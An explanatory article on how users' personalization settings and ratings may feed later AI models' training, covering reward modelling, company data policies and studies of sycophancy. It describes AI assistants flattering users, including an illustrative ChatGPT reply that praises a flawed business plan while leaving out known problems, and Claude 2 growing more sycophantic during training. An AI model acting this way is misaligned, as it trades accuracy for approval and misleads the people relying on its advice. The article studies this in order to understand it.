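# Feedback loops between users' personalization choices and the training data of later AI models

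## What is the loop between users' choices and later models?

Users can often personalize the replies of an AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, through settings, written instructions or stored memory. They also react to the replies by rating them, picking one of two, continuing the conversation or closing the window. A preference signal is any recorded sign that a user liked a reply. Companies train later models on some of these signals and some of the replies. Users then react to the later models' replies, which creates a feedback loop. The worry is that the loop could make assistants more flattering, or more alike, with each round, without anyone having chosen that result.

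A ChatGPT user opens her settings and picks a persona, a style or character for the assistant, which OpenAI calls a "personality". The options include Professional and Cynical. She chooses Friendly, which OpenAI describes as warm and chatty, and also turns up a separate control for warmth. In OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, the warmer sample answer to a request for job interview tips opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one opens with company research.

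Then she pastes in a plan to quit her job and rent out kayaks on a reservoir. ChatGPT tells her the plan is brave and well thought through. It doesn't mention that the reservoir is closed to boats for seven months of the year, which is in her own notes, or that she would still have to make loan payments during those months. She is pleased and presses the thumbs-up.

The Friendly persona didn't require this. OpenAI describes it as giving replies that bring out trade-offs and likely outcomes, and a warm reply could have mentioned the closed season kindly. The problem was what ChatGPT told her, regardless of tone. This is called sycophancy, which means agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant.

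The persona and warmth setting she chose stay with her account and shape her later chats. Her thumbs-up goes to OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on the entire conversation behind a rating, even if the user has opted out of training in general. If it does, the training data for the next model will include a plan, a reply that praised it and a mark of approval. One such record would have no noticeable effect, but several million might if they show the same preference.

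### How an assistant learns what people like

Companies build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". Early in training, the model's predictions are more or less random, but later it predicts "right", "around" or "back". Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, the large set of numbers that determine its predictions.

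The resulting model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, since a likely continuation of a question is another question. So the next stage is fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples of good replies. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes these examples as ideal responses written by humans or existing models. When existing models write them, their habits can pass to the new model.

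In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model writes replies to a prompt, the training system scores them, and replies like the high-scoring ones become more likely. OpenAI combines several scores, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and the weight it gives each score shapes the resulting model.

Whether users like an answer is hard to score, because there is no answer key and nobody can read the huge number of replies that a model writes in training. Developers therefore train another model, called a reward model, to predict how well people would rate a reply. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, sets out the usual recipe. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick one. The reward model gives each reply a score, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which also underlies chess rankings,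 turns the scores into a probability. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Say the flattering reply to the kayak plan scores 1.5 and a candid one scores 1.0. The formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.62, so about 62 people in 100 should prefer the flattering reply. Scores of 11.5 and 11.0 would give the same answer, because the formula uses only the difference between them. In training, developers work backwards from people's choices to find the scores that make those choices most probable. If 62 people in 100 picked the flattering reply, the best-fitting difference is ln(62/38), or about 0.49.

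The formula is an approximation, as Lambert notes. It gives each reply one score, as if everyone shared the same taste, with some noise. A split of 62 to 38 produces the same scores whether everyone slightly prefers praise or 62 people love it and 38 can't stand it. The scores also don't record why people chose as they did, and the kayak user, for example, may just have liked the layout.

A mild preference can also turn into a strong habit. If 62% of people prefer flattery, the trained model can flatter more than 62% of the time, because reinforcement learning pushes towards whatever scores higher, and the flattering reply scores higher every time. Developers commonly limit this with a penalty for straying from the starting model. With a penalty of strength β, the best balance between score and penalty multiplies the odds of the flattering reply against the candid one by e^(0.5/β). A model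 that began at even odds ends up flattering 62% of the time when β is 1. When β is 0.1, the odds become about 148 to 1.

A thumbs-up does not fit the formula directly because it rates a single reply rather than comparing two. A developer can instead train a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up and use that probability as the score. OpenAI also collects side-by-side comparisons from users, at least when it tests a new model on a small group before release.

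### What has to happen for the loop to close

For the kayak user's click to feed a loop, five things have to hold together:

1. Users favour agreeable replies over replies that correct them.
2. The company records that preference.
3. The record enters training, with enough weight to matter.
4. The resulting change reaches users who did not ask for it.
5. The new model shapes the next round of choices.

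None of these is certain. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) describe a related loop, in which Democrats and Republicans choose different assistants and each assistant drifts towards its own audience. They say this loop also depends on several uncertain conditions holding at once. It might fail if, for example, users care more about price than politics, or the company balances the feedback before training on it.

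The kayak loop could break just as easily. If the user had waited to rate the reply until her bank turned down the loan, she might well have pressed thumbs-down. OpenAI might use the rating only to look for faults. It might train on the rating but give it so little weight relative to the accuracy scores that the model hardly changes. Or the model might learn something narrow, such as encouraging only people who have set Warmth to More, so people on the default setting would never see the change.

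There is a loop only if the new model changes the data collected after it. Otherwise, users' tastes would move the model some distance and the movement would stop. The new model can change the data even if nobody's preferences change. If it flatters more, people choose between more flattering replies, and even the less flattering of the two may be more flattering than anything the old model wrote. People may also get used to praise and start to rate replies lower when they lack it. Those who dislike the flattery may leave, so later data would no longer include their thumbs-downs.

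Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, describe a version of this loop that involves users' beliefs. A model learns opinions from its users and repeats them back. The users take it for an independent source and grow more confident, and the model then learns from their added confidence as though it were new evidence, so the same opinion is counted repeatedly. Qiu and colleagues compare this with the echo chambers that people attribute to recommender systems, the software that picks posts and videos. In their view, a recommender fits its choices to each person, while today's language models learn mostly from all their users together, so everyone could end up in the same echo chamber.

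### Three routes back into training

The kayak conversation could return to training as a rating, as an example or as a web page.

When a user's choice is used as a rating, it helps set the reward for training a later model. The rating conveys roughly that replies like this one please people. During reinforcement learning, the new model writes its own replies and the reward sorts them, so the model can arrive at forms of praise that no user ever saw or rated. How far it goes with praise depends heavily on how much weight the company gives users' ratings.

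When a reply that a user praised is added to the fine-tuning set as an example, the new model learns to imitate it, including its wording and any verbal tics. Model-written text can also enter training without any user's approval. OpenAI says that it increasingly uses synthetic data, including material generated by its own models, and Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models among the sources for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But if a company keeps only the replies that users liked, its users curate the training data by selecting which outputs the next model learns from.

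Chatbot replies reach later models more slowly through the web. Suppose the user posts her plan on a public forum with ChatGPT's compliments pasted underneath. Months later a crawler, a program that collects web pages, picks up the post, and the text goes into pretraining data, quite possibly a competitor's. The data doesn't include her thumbs-up, but people tend to post replies that pleased or amused them, so there is still some loose selection, which no company controls. Published machine text is also one possible source of model collapse, the loss of variety and accuracy that can follow when models train repeatedly on earlier models' outputs.

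Some new models are trained afresh instead of being built on an old one, so they don't directly inherit its habits. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, describes that model as neither a modification nor a fine-tune of a prior one. In such cases, anything the old model picked up from its users can reach the new model only through the data, the scoring or the decisions of the people who build it.

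### One user's settings and everyone's model

Much of what people call personalization does not change the shared model. A persona, a warmth setting, custom instructions and saved memories work more or less as notes that the model receives along with the user's message, and the weights stay the same for everybody. The kayak user's warmth setting does not affect her neighbour, and the extra warmth goes away if she returns to the default settings. Flattery that arises in this way may still harm her, but it is not evidence of a loop.

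A change to a model's weights affects everyone who uses the model, whatever their settings. A user can ask for blunter answers, and may get them, but no setting undoes the change to the weights.

In practice the two are hard to separate. Törnberg and colleagues point out that feedback can shift a model as a whole towards its audience, or teach it to answer each person according to the information it has about them. Learning to tailor answers changes the shared weights, even though two users comparing replies would see differences and might attribute them to their settings. Companies also train their models to perform the personas they offer, and that training can affect replies outside those personas. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traces a verbal habit in ordinary replies to rewards it had given under a single persona.

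### Flattery and homogenization

People fear two outcomes from the loop, sycophancy and homogenization. Homogenization is a shrinking range of styles, ideas or opinions across models or across the people who use them. Discussions of the loop often conflate the two outcomes, but evidence for one may not be evidence for the other.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, a preference or a self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. The same praise might have been fair if the reservoir had stayed open all year and the sums had worked out. OpenAI's 2025 account of sycophancy in ChatGPT also includes behavior that need not involve compliments, such as validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Measuring sycophancy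 therefore requires a standard for what the user ought to have heard, not just a count of how often the assistant agrees.

Researchers can detect homogenization without judging whether any given reply was right. A single reply can't show it, so they need many replies, or the writing of many users, from at least two dates, and a measure of how much these texts differ from one another.

Flattery and homogenization can each occur without the other. An assistant that praises both a socialist and a libertarian for their political insight flatters them but leaves them as far apart as before. If it instead gives everyone the same accurate five-point answer, it flatters nobody but considerably narrows the range of answers people receive. Users' feedback might even push models apart, as in the partisan loop, while each audience hears less and less that it disagrees with. Flattery and homogenization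 could also occur together if every assistant settled on a style of praise.

If a new model flatters more than the last one, or its replies vary less, users' choices are only one possible cause. The company may have rewritten its guidelines, hired contractors who write cheerful examples, or decided that a warm product sells. To show that the loop caused the change, someone would have to train two versions of a model that differ only in whether their training data included users' signals, then compare how each version affects the choices people make next.

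## What do companies record about users' choices, and what may they train on?

The kayak user's choices can influence a later model only if OpenAI records them and allows itself to train on the record. She picked the Friendly setting and rated the conversation, and OpenAI might treat these two choices differently. It may train on the conversation she rated. It is much harder to find out whether it also records the setting, although the setting helps explain why she liked the reply.

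### The settings people can change

ChatGPT has a default style and six alternatives: Friendly, Professional, Cynical, Candid, Quirky and Efficient. OpenAI recommends Candid for checking a plan when sugarcoating would be unhelpful, so that style might have suited the kayak user better.

The finer controls, which arrived on 19 December 2025, let users choose more, less or the default amount of warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are* (2025). OpenAI intends the lower settings for warmth and enthusiasm to change only the tone, not the length or completeness of replies. Engadget thinks the controls probably stem from the outcry earlier that year, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o and users found it less friendly. If so, users' reactions changed ChatGPT through a decision by its designers, not through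 training data.

ChatGPT users can also write custom instructions to tell ChatGPT what it should know about them and how they want it to respond (OpenAI, *Personalizing ChatGPT*, 2026). OpenAI's *The power of personalized AI* (2025) lists example traits including "chatty", "witty" and "encouraging". Memory adds details from earlier chats.

Other assistants have similar controls under different names. Anthropic's *Understanding Claude's personalization features* describes instructions for a whole account or a single project, and styles, which set Claude's tone and format. Users can build a custom style from their own writing. Claude also has a memory, which Anthropic gave to all users in March 2026. Glennon's *Claude Has a Memory. Here’s How to Use It* explains that this memory keeps a running summary of each user, including how they like replies formatted. According to Google's *Gemini Apps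 Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini users can save instructions, build customized versions called Gems, and edit a summary of what Gemini has gathered about them.

xAI (2025), now called SpaceXSI, suggested telling its assistant Grok to be "fun", to play a wizard or to be "unhinged", which might make it sound like an amateur comic and sometimes cause offence. Grok can also use a person's activity on the social network X to tailor its replies.

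People can ask Meta AI to remember things in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, according to Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025). Meta also tailors replies using what it already knows about a person's age, gender and interests, which it works out partly from the posts and ads they interact with. Someone can therefore receive and react to a tailored reply without opening a settings menu.

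### What the policies allow

Stanford CIS's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports on a study of AI developers' privacy policies. The study found that six leading US companies feed users' inputs back into their models, and that only some let consumers opt out.

Defaults matter because many people never change them. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, the training switch, labelled "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for Free, Plus and Pro accounts. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* presents training as something users choose to allow, but Stanford CIS describes the policy Anthropic introduced in 2025 as training unless users opt out. Google trains on chats while the Keep activity setting is on. Under SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), people who log in to Grok can choose whether to allow training, while those who don't log in grant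 full training rights wherever the law permits.

Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training sources and adds new data continuously. According to Meta's *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025), it also planned to train on these interactions in the EU, along with adults' public posts, and people there could object to the use of their public data.

| Company | Consumer chats | Submitted feedback | How long it keeps data | Business use |
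|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains on them by default; users can opt out | May train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No training by default |
| Anthropic | Trains on them if the user's setting allows it | May train on it; stores the whole conversation for up to 5 years | Up to 5 years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days | No training by default, but feedback may release a chat |
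| Google | Trains on them while Keep activity is on | May use it, with the last 24 hours of chats, even when Keep activity is off | 18 months by default; up to 3 years for chats that reviewers have read | Separate terms; administrators control storage |
| Meta | Trains on interactions with its AI | Collects it along with prompts and replies | Collects continuously, with no single time frame | May use messages people send to businesses that use its AI |
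| xAI | Trains on them unless a logged-in user opts out | May train on it, even after an opt-out | Until the user deletes a chat, then up to 30 days, with exceptions | No training |

The effect of opting out of training varies by company. OpenAI and xAI promise not to train on new conversations after a user opts out. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company also stops using the person's earlier chats in future training runs, though it can't remove them from models already trained or runs in progress. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* sets a shorter retention period for people who decline training.

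Most of these promises have exceptions. Google may use anonymized data from chats to improve its services, whatever the user's settings. Anthropic may train models for its safeguards team on conversations it flags for safety review. OpenAI may train on sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work, even if the user has turned training off.

Temporary chats are the simplest way for a user to keep a conversation out of training. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days for safety purposes, and Google keeps them for 72 hours. Claude's version is called Incognito and Grok's is called Private Chat. A temporary chat in ChatGPT can still draw on the user's memories and custom instructions, so it may be fully personalized even though it isn't used to train later models. If the user saves it, it becomes an ordinary chat and their usual training setting applies.

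The policies are most alike on feedback. A thumbs-up can allow a company to train on a conversation that it otherwise could not. OpenAI, Google and xAI all reserve the right to use feedback from people who have otherwise opted out. X advises people who use Grok inside the social network to avoid the thumbs buttons if they don't want this. Reporting feedback may have the same effect for Anthropic's business customers. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains how an organization's owner can turn the buttons off.

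Companies do not necessarily train on everything they are entitled to use, or learn only what pleased people. Google has human reviewers check some chats for inaccurate, harmful or low-quality replies and suggest better ones, which it uses to improve its models. If the kayak user had been talking to Gemini, a reviewer might have noticed the closed season and written a reply that mentioned it. Google would then have trained its next model on that reply, even though the user had approved one that left the closed season out.

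### Does the persona go with the chat?

Anthropic gives the clearest answer. The chat data it may use to improve its models includes "custom styles or conversation preferences", and so does the record it stores when someone presses a thumbs button. For business customers, the feedback record also includes model settings. Anthropic unlinks feedback from the person's user ID before using it, and doesn't combine it with the person's other conversations. The feedback record alone can therefore show that a user liked a reply in a certain style, but not whether they like most replies in that style.

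Google lists saved instructions and Gems among the information it collects, and says it uses this information to improve its services, including its generative models. That wording is broad enough to cover training on a person's instructions, but Google doesn't say whether it attaches them to each chat.

OpenAI is even less specific. It gives prompts, replies, images and files as examples of what it may use to improve its models, and its help pages on personalities and characteristics don't mention training. Users can turn memory and training off separately, but that doesn't show whether a chat used for training includes the persona, warmth setting or memories that shaped it.

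Whether xAI may train on a Grok user's settings depends on how it classifies them. xAI's European privacy policy lists user content and feedback among the data it uses to train models. It lists technical usage data for improving the service and keeping it secure, but not for training models. An instruction typed into the chat, such as a request that Grok be unhinged, would presumably count as content, while a persona picked from a menu might count as either content or usage data.

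A company could also use the number of people who choose each persona to guide the training of later models, which is different from attaching a persona to a chat. If a million people switched to Friendly, OpenAI could take that as evidence that its default was too cold and raise the reward for warmth in the next model. OpenAI has rewarded replies under the since-retired Nerdy persona, but that is not the same as learning from how many people pick a persona. None of the five companies' policies described here commits the company to using persona counts this way or rules it out.

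It is similarly unclear how companies use other preference signals. Google collects interaction logs, and SpaceXSI claims the right to use Grok usage data for any lawful purpose, but neither company says whether it treats continued chatting as a sign of satisfaction. Meta lists "human ratings" among its training data labels but doesn't say whether users or paid workers provide them. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, notes that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers the feedback people give to its AI, so Meta at least collects users' opinions.

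### Rating a style you asked for

A chat held under a persona is unusual evidence because the user chose the style before rating it. If she chose a warm persona, her thumbs-up on a warm reply is evidence that the reply suited someone who wanted warmth, but not good evidence that other people want warmth too.

Suppose that 20% of users pick Friendly and approve of 90% of the warm replies they get, while the other 80% keep the default setting and approve of 70% of their more neutral replies. If a developer pools the ratings and discards the settings, warm replies will seem to do better by 20 points. But if default users would approve of only 60% of warm replies, making everyone's assistant warm would lower overall approval from 74% to 66%. Although users rated honestly, the developer would have mistaken a difference between two groups of people for a difference between two kinds of reply.

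Side-by-side comparisons are less prone to this mistake. If a user on Friendly sees two replies, both should be warm. Say that her liking for warmth adds the same amount, c, to each score. In the Bradley–Terry formula only the difference between the scores counts, and

(a + c) − (b + c) = a − b

so the extra liking cancels out. It doesn't cancel if people who choose Friendly also have a stronger taste for praise. The comparison then measures how much more they like the flattering reply than the candid one, and a reward model trained on the pooled data will partly apply their taste to everyone.

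Keeping the personality setting with the chat would help, because a model could then learn to be warm when someone asks for warmth. But the label would have to be accurate, which is difficult in ChatGPT. Changing the personality affects existing conversations as well as new ones, so a long chat may contain replies written under two or three personalities. If OpenAI recorded only the latest, it would mislabel the earlier replies. A saved memory that asks for a serious tone can also override the Friendly personality. And ChatGPT doesn't apply the personality to everything it writes. A user on Friendly who asks for code to calculate shipping costs should get plain code, and OpenAI can't learn anything about friendliness from her approval of it.

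The default setting is ambiguous too. Some users who keep it have tried the alternatives and prefer it, while others don't know the menu exists.

### Whose reactions are missing

The users whose chats and ratings go into training are not a random sample. Business accounts are the largest group that the policies exclude outright. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on chats from its Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces, or on what developers send through its API, which lets other software use its models. People at work may be less tolerant of a pleasant wrong answer, since they may have to explain it to a client. If so, the consumer data will underrepresent users who object to such answers.

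Consumers who opt out are also missing from the data, except when they press a thumbs button, so a company may see little from them besides the replies they felt strongly enough to rate. Temporary chats probably skew the data further, because people have more reason to use them for questions about an illness or a debt than for a recipe. With Grok, by contrast, some people outside the EU and UK who use it without logging in can't opt out, so casual visitors may contribute more than regular users who have found the opt-out setting.

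Some users allow training but never rate a reply. Companies can still train models on the text of their chats, but without a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI's and Anthropic's help pages on training don't include the share of replies that users rate, so outsiders can't tell how large this group is.

Feedback becomes misleading when some kinds of reply prompt more of it than others, though a low rate of feedback would do little harm by itself. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 flattering replies and 10,000 candid ones each satisfy 60% of the people who get them. For both kinds, 1% of dissatisfied people press thumbs-down, which gives 40 thumbs-downs each. But praise makes people more likely to click, so 3% of those satisfied with a flattering reply press thumbs-up, against 1% of those satisfied with a candid one. The flattering replies get 180 thumbs-ups and the candid ones 60, so flattery appears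 to have 82% approval and candour 60%, although people were equally happy with both. If 3% of satisfied people had pressed thumbs-up after either kind of reply, both would have scored 82%, and the comparison would have been fair.

These figures are invented, and the bias could run the other way. People might accept praise without thinking about it and press thumbs-up only when an assistant catches an expensive mistake. No one can tell from a privacy policy which happens more often, because that depends on how users behave.

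Users who leave because of the flattery are missing from later data, and that bias can build up from one model to the next. The data can also miss regret, because users usually feel it after they have given a rating. Suppose the kayak user had made her plan with Gemini, rated the praise highly and deleted the chat in embarrassment when the bank turned her down. If a reviewer had already read the chat, deleting it would not remove Google's copy. Google keeps reviewed chats and related feedback for up to three years, so it could still have her high rating after she had come to regret it.

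## Do users prefer agreement, and have models drifted towards it?

The loop works only if users favour agreeable replies over replies that correct them. Researchers have looked for this preference in the choices that developers train reward models on, and in experiments where people chat with different kinds of assistants. The evidence shows fairly consistently that people like some agreement, but not that they want more than today's assistants already give.

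### What people chose in the training data

Much of the worry goes back to an analysis by Anthropic researchers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers picked the more helpful of two replies. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts people's choices from those features:

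P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

Each φ is 1 if reply A has more of a feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they have the same amount. Each α is the weight of that feature in people's choices. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference between the two scores split into the contributions of each feature.

Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of a reply being preferred to its rival. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so a reply that agreed with the user but was otherwise equal to its rival would be preferred at most about 56 times in 100. Truthfulness also improved a reply's chances.

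Sharma and colleagues then examined the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more inclined to praise work that users said they liked, and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers generated up to 32 replies and kept the one the reward model scored highest, two of their three measures of sycophancy fell, though by less than with a version of the reward model they had prompted to value truth. The same reward model could thus increase or reduce sycophancy, depending on how developers used it.

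In another test, crowdworkers chose between a reply that corrected a misconception and a persuasive one that endorsed it. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. These crowdworkers didn't hold the misconceptions themselves and couldn't look anything up, so when they chose wrongly, the reply had probably misled them rather than flattered them.

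In 2026 Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta re-examined HH-RLHF along with two other datasets, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people who compare models on an open website. Community Alignment collects choices from annotators in five countries and aims to capture differences in values. They had a model grade how much each reply validated the user, then checked whether the preferred reply was the more agreeable one.

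| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, people picked the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues rightly call this preference weak, but 59% isn't far below the 62% in the kayak example. Training with the same light penalty (a β of 0.1) would multiply the odds of the agreeable reply more than 30 times, if the reward model learns to reward agreement itself. Sharma and colleagues tried to hold other qualities fixed, but these percentages don't, so some of the agreeable replies may have won because they were better written.

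Many of the agreeable replies that users preferred also deserved to be preferred. In HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, preferred replies were clearly more validating when the user had made a correct factual claim. The preference for agreement is more troubling when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the preferred reply was more agreeable by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly less agreeable in Community Alignment. When the stakes were higher, the preference for agreement was stronger in Chatbot Arena and weaker in HH-RLHF.

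Of the three datasets, Chatbot Arena is the most like a company's own feedback, since its voters are ordinary users who pick the reply they like. Worryingly, it also showed the largest margin for undeserved agreement. Deserved agreement could cause trouble too, because a reward model trained mostly on examples where the user is right might learn to reward agreement even when the user is wrong.

### Taking the user's side in a quarrel

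A crowdworker who compares two replies has nothing at stake. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 participants who had something at stake or imagined that they did.

In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had decided against the person whose place they took. Participants read an AI reply that either took that person's side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed GPT-4o to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

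After the live chats, people whose assistant had taken their side felt 25% more in the right than those whose assistant had criticized them, and were 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 62% and 28%. In both experiments, people rated the agreeable replies 9% higher for quality, trusted the assistant 6 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

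Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* in March 2026 under the same title, with a third experiment that brought the total to 2,405 participants. They told some of the new participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI, but its agreement affected their judgment just as much.

A friendly tone did not significantly change how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. If that holds more widely, turning down ChatGPT's warmth setting would do little to protect people from flattering advice.

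The experiments compare an assistant that approves of the user with one that disapproves. None of them tested balanced advice, and this gap matters for the feedback loop. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge it, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. A preference for approval over disapproval is less surprising than a preference for flattery over balanced advice would be. In the live experiment, the researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants were presumably in the right and had good reason to give a low rating to an assistant that kept telling them they were wrong.

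### Would people like still more agreement?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions about style, which let them compare flattery with an ordinary assistant. An "objective" version had instructions to judge claims on their merits, hold its position unless the user offered new evidence, and stay respectful. The other two were sycophantic, one mildly and one to the point of endorsing false claims.

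The researchers first asked each version factual questions and repeatedly pushed it towards a wrong answer. The objective version ended up correct on 81.9% of the questions, the baseline on 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version on 44.7% and the extreme one on 8.7%. All four scored between 53% and 55% on a separate test of general knowledge without any pressure, which suggests that the instructions changed how easily the model gave way but barely affected its general knowledge.

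Then 200 people each used one of the versions to discuss three policy questions, about content moderation, a four-day working week and single-use plastics. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version about 0.8 points lower than the baseline for respect, 0.6 lower for satisfaction and 0.5 lower for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the baseline on any of these. An assistant that would abandon nearly any correct answer under pressure was therefore about as popular as the baseline.

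Participants changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. They came away less confident more often with the objective version (13.9% of discussions) than with the baseline (3.6%). In a second study, 198 people revised emails using the assistant's feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ detectably between versions of the assistant.

These ratings don't show that people knowingly prefer wrong answers, because the policy questions had no right answers and the researchers measured accuracy separately. The objective version may also have sounded colder, since its instructions affected tone as well as agreement. Only about 50 people discussed policy with each version, so the study could easily have missed a small preference for extra flattery.

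*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports an experiment large enough to look for a small effect. In March 2026, the researchers recruited 1,510 US adults, who had about 10,000 conversations with an assistant. Each person made ten decisions, drawn from 30 tasks that economists use to study behaviour. The tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing in a fund, forecasting a company's earnings, estimating a tax bill and rating a government policy.

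For each task, participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided straight away or chatted with an assistant for up to four minutes before deciding. The baseline assistant had instructions designed to make it resemble ChatGPT. A more sycophantic assistant had the same instructions, plus a request to help participants feel confident about their initial leaning. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2.

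People liked the more sycophantic assistant slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the baseline. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, a choice the researchers honored for a few participants. These differences are tiny, and the last is only marginally significant. But if users always rewarded more agreement, all three should have favored the sycophantic assistant.

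### Agreeable advice that brought people closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann mainly asked whether flattering advice pushes people further in the direction they already favour. Both assistants slanted their advice. In the baseline chats, 62% of the assistant's arguments supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic assistant.

The researchers compared people who leaned towards a high answer, such as sending the stranger a lot of money, with people who leaned towards a low one. Without a chat, the two groups' final decisions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. After a baseline chat, those leaning high came down by 0.113 standard deviations and those leaning low went up by 0.103. The gap therefore changed by

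−0.113 − 0.103 = −0.216

which is about a fifth of its original size. With the more sycophantic assistant the gap barely changed. So extra sycophancy did harm, in the sense that it cancelled the benefit of talking to the assistant, but it didn't drive people apart compared with no chat at all.

The gap narrowed in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only 10. It widened by a marginally significant amount in just one, where people said what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Of 249 experts whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the assistant would push people further apart.

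Information seems to explain at least part of the effect. On tasks with a correct answer, people made smaller errors after a baseline chat. Decisions also moved closer together when the assistant stated more facts. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect an assistant to take their side and correct for this. For example, if an honest adviser would tell someone to send a stranger $1.20, an assistant might add 30 cents because the person is feeling generous. A person who expects this takes off 30 cents and gets back to $1.20. If the assistant adds 60 cents instead, the same correction leaves the person at $1.50. People who rarely use AI might not correct for flattery at all, and the gap did narrow less among participants who used AI less than once a week.

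This study is the best evidence against the idea that flattering assistants generally make people more extreme, because it covers many kinds of decision and includes people who got no AI advice. But the chats were short and most of the decisions were impersonal. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have a stronger effect on matters closer to people's identity.

### How the findings fit together

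The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they compare different amounts of agreement. Suppose assistants range from 0 (always critical) to 10 (always flattering), and a typical user is happiest with a 6. A harsh assistant at 1 is five points away from that, while an ordinary assistant at 5 and a flattering one at 7 are each one point away. Researchers who compared the harsh assistant with the flattering one would find a strong preference for flattery, roughly as Cheng and colleagues did. Researchers who compared the ordinary assistant with the flattering one would find no preference, as Naveed and Fain did.

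If people's tastes work like this, training on their ratings should move a model towards 6 and then stop. That loop would be much less alarming than one with no limit, although 6 may still be more agreement than the facts warrant. Training might also overshoot 6. If a reward model learned mainly from comparisons of replies between 1 and 5, where the more agreeable reply always won, it might score a reply at 9 higher still. Developers would have to collect ratings of replies at 9 to find out that people disliked them.

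How much users prefer agreement probably also depends on the subject. Admitting fault in a quarrel with a friend hurts people's pride more than changing a stock market forecast does. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral tasks and the rest, but their moral tasks involved things like sharing $3 with a stranger. In Chatbot Arena, users favored undeserved agreement on moral and personal matters by a large margin, which suggests that people might want more flattery about their own lives than about investments. The margin on the same matters is small in HH-RLHF, so this remains unsettled.

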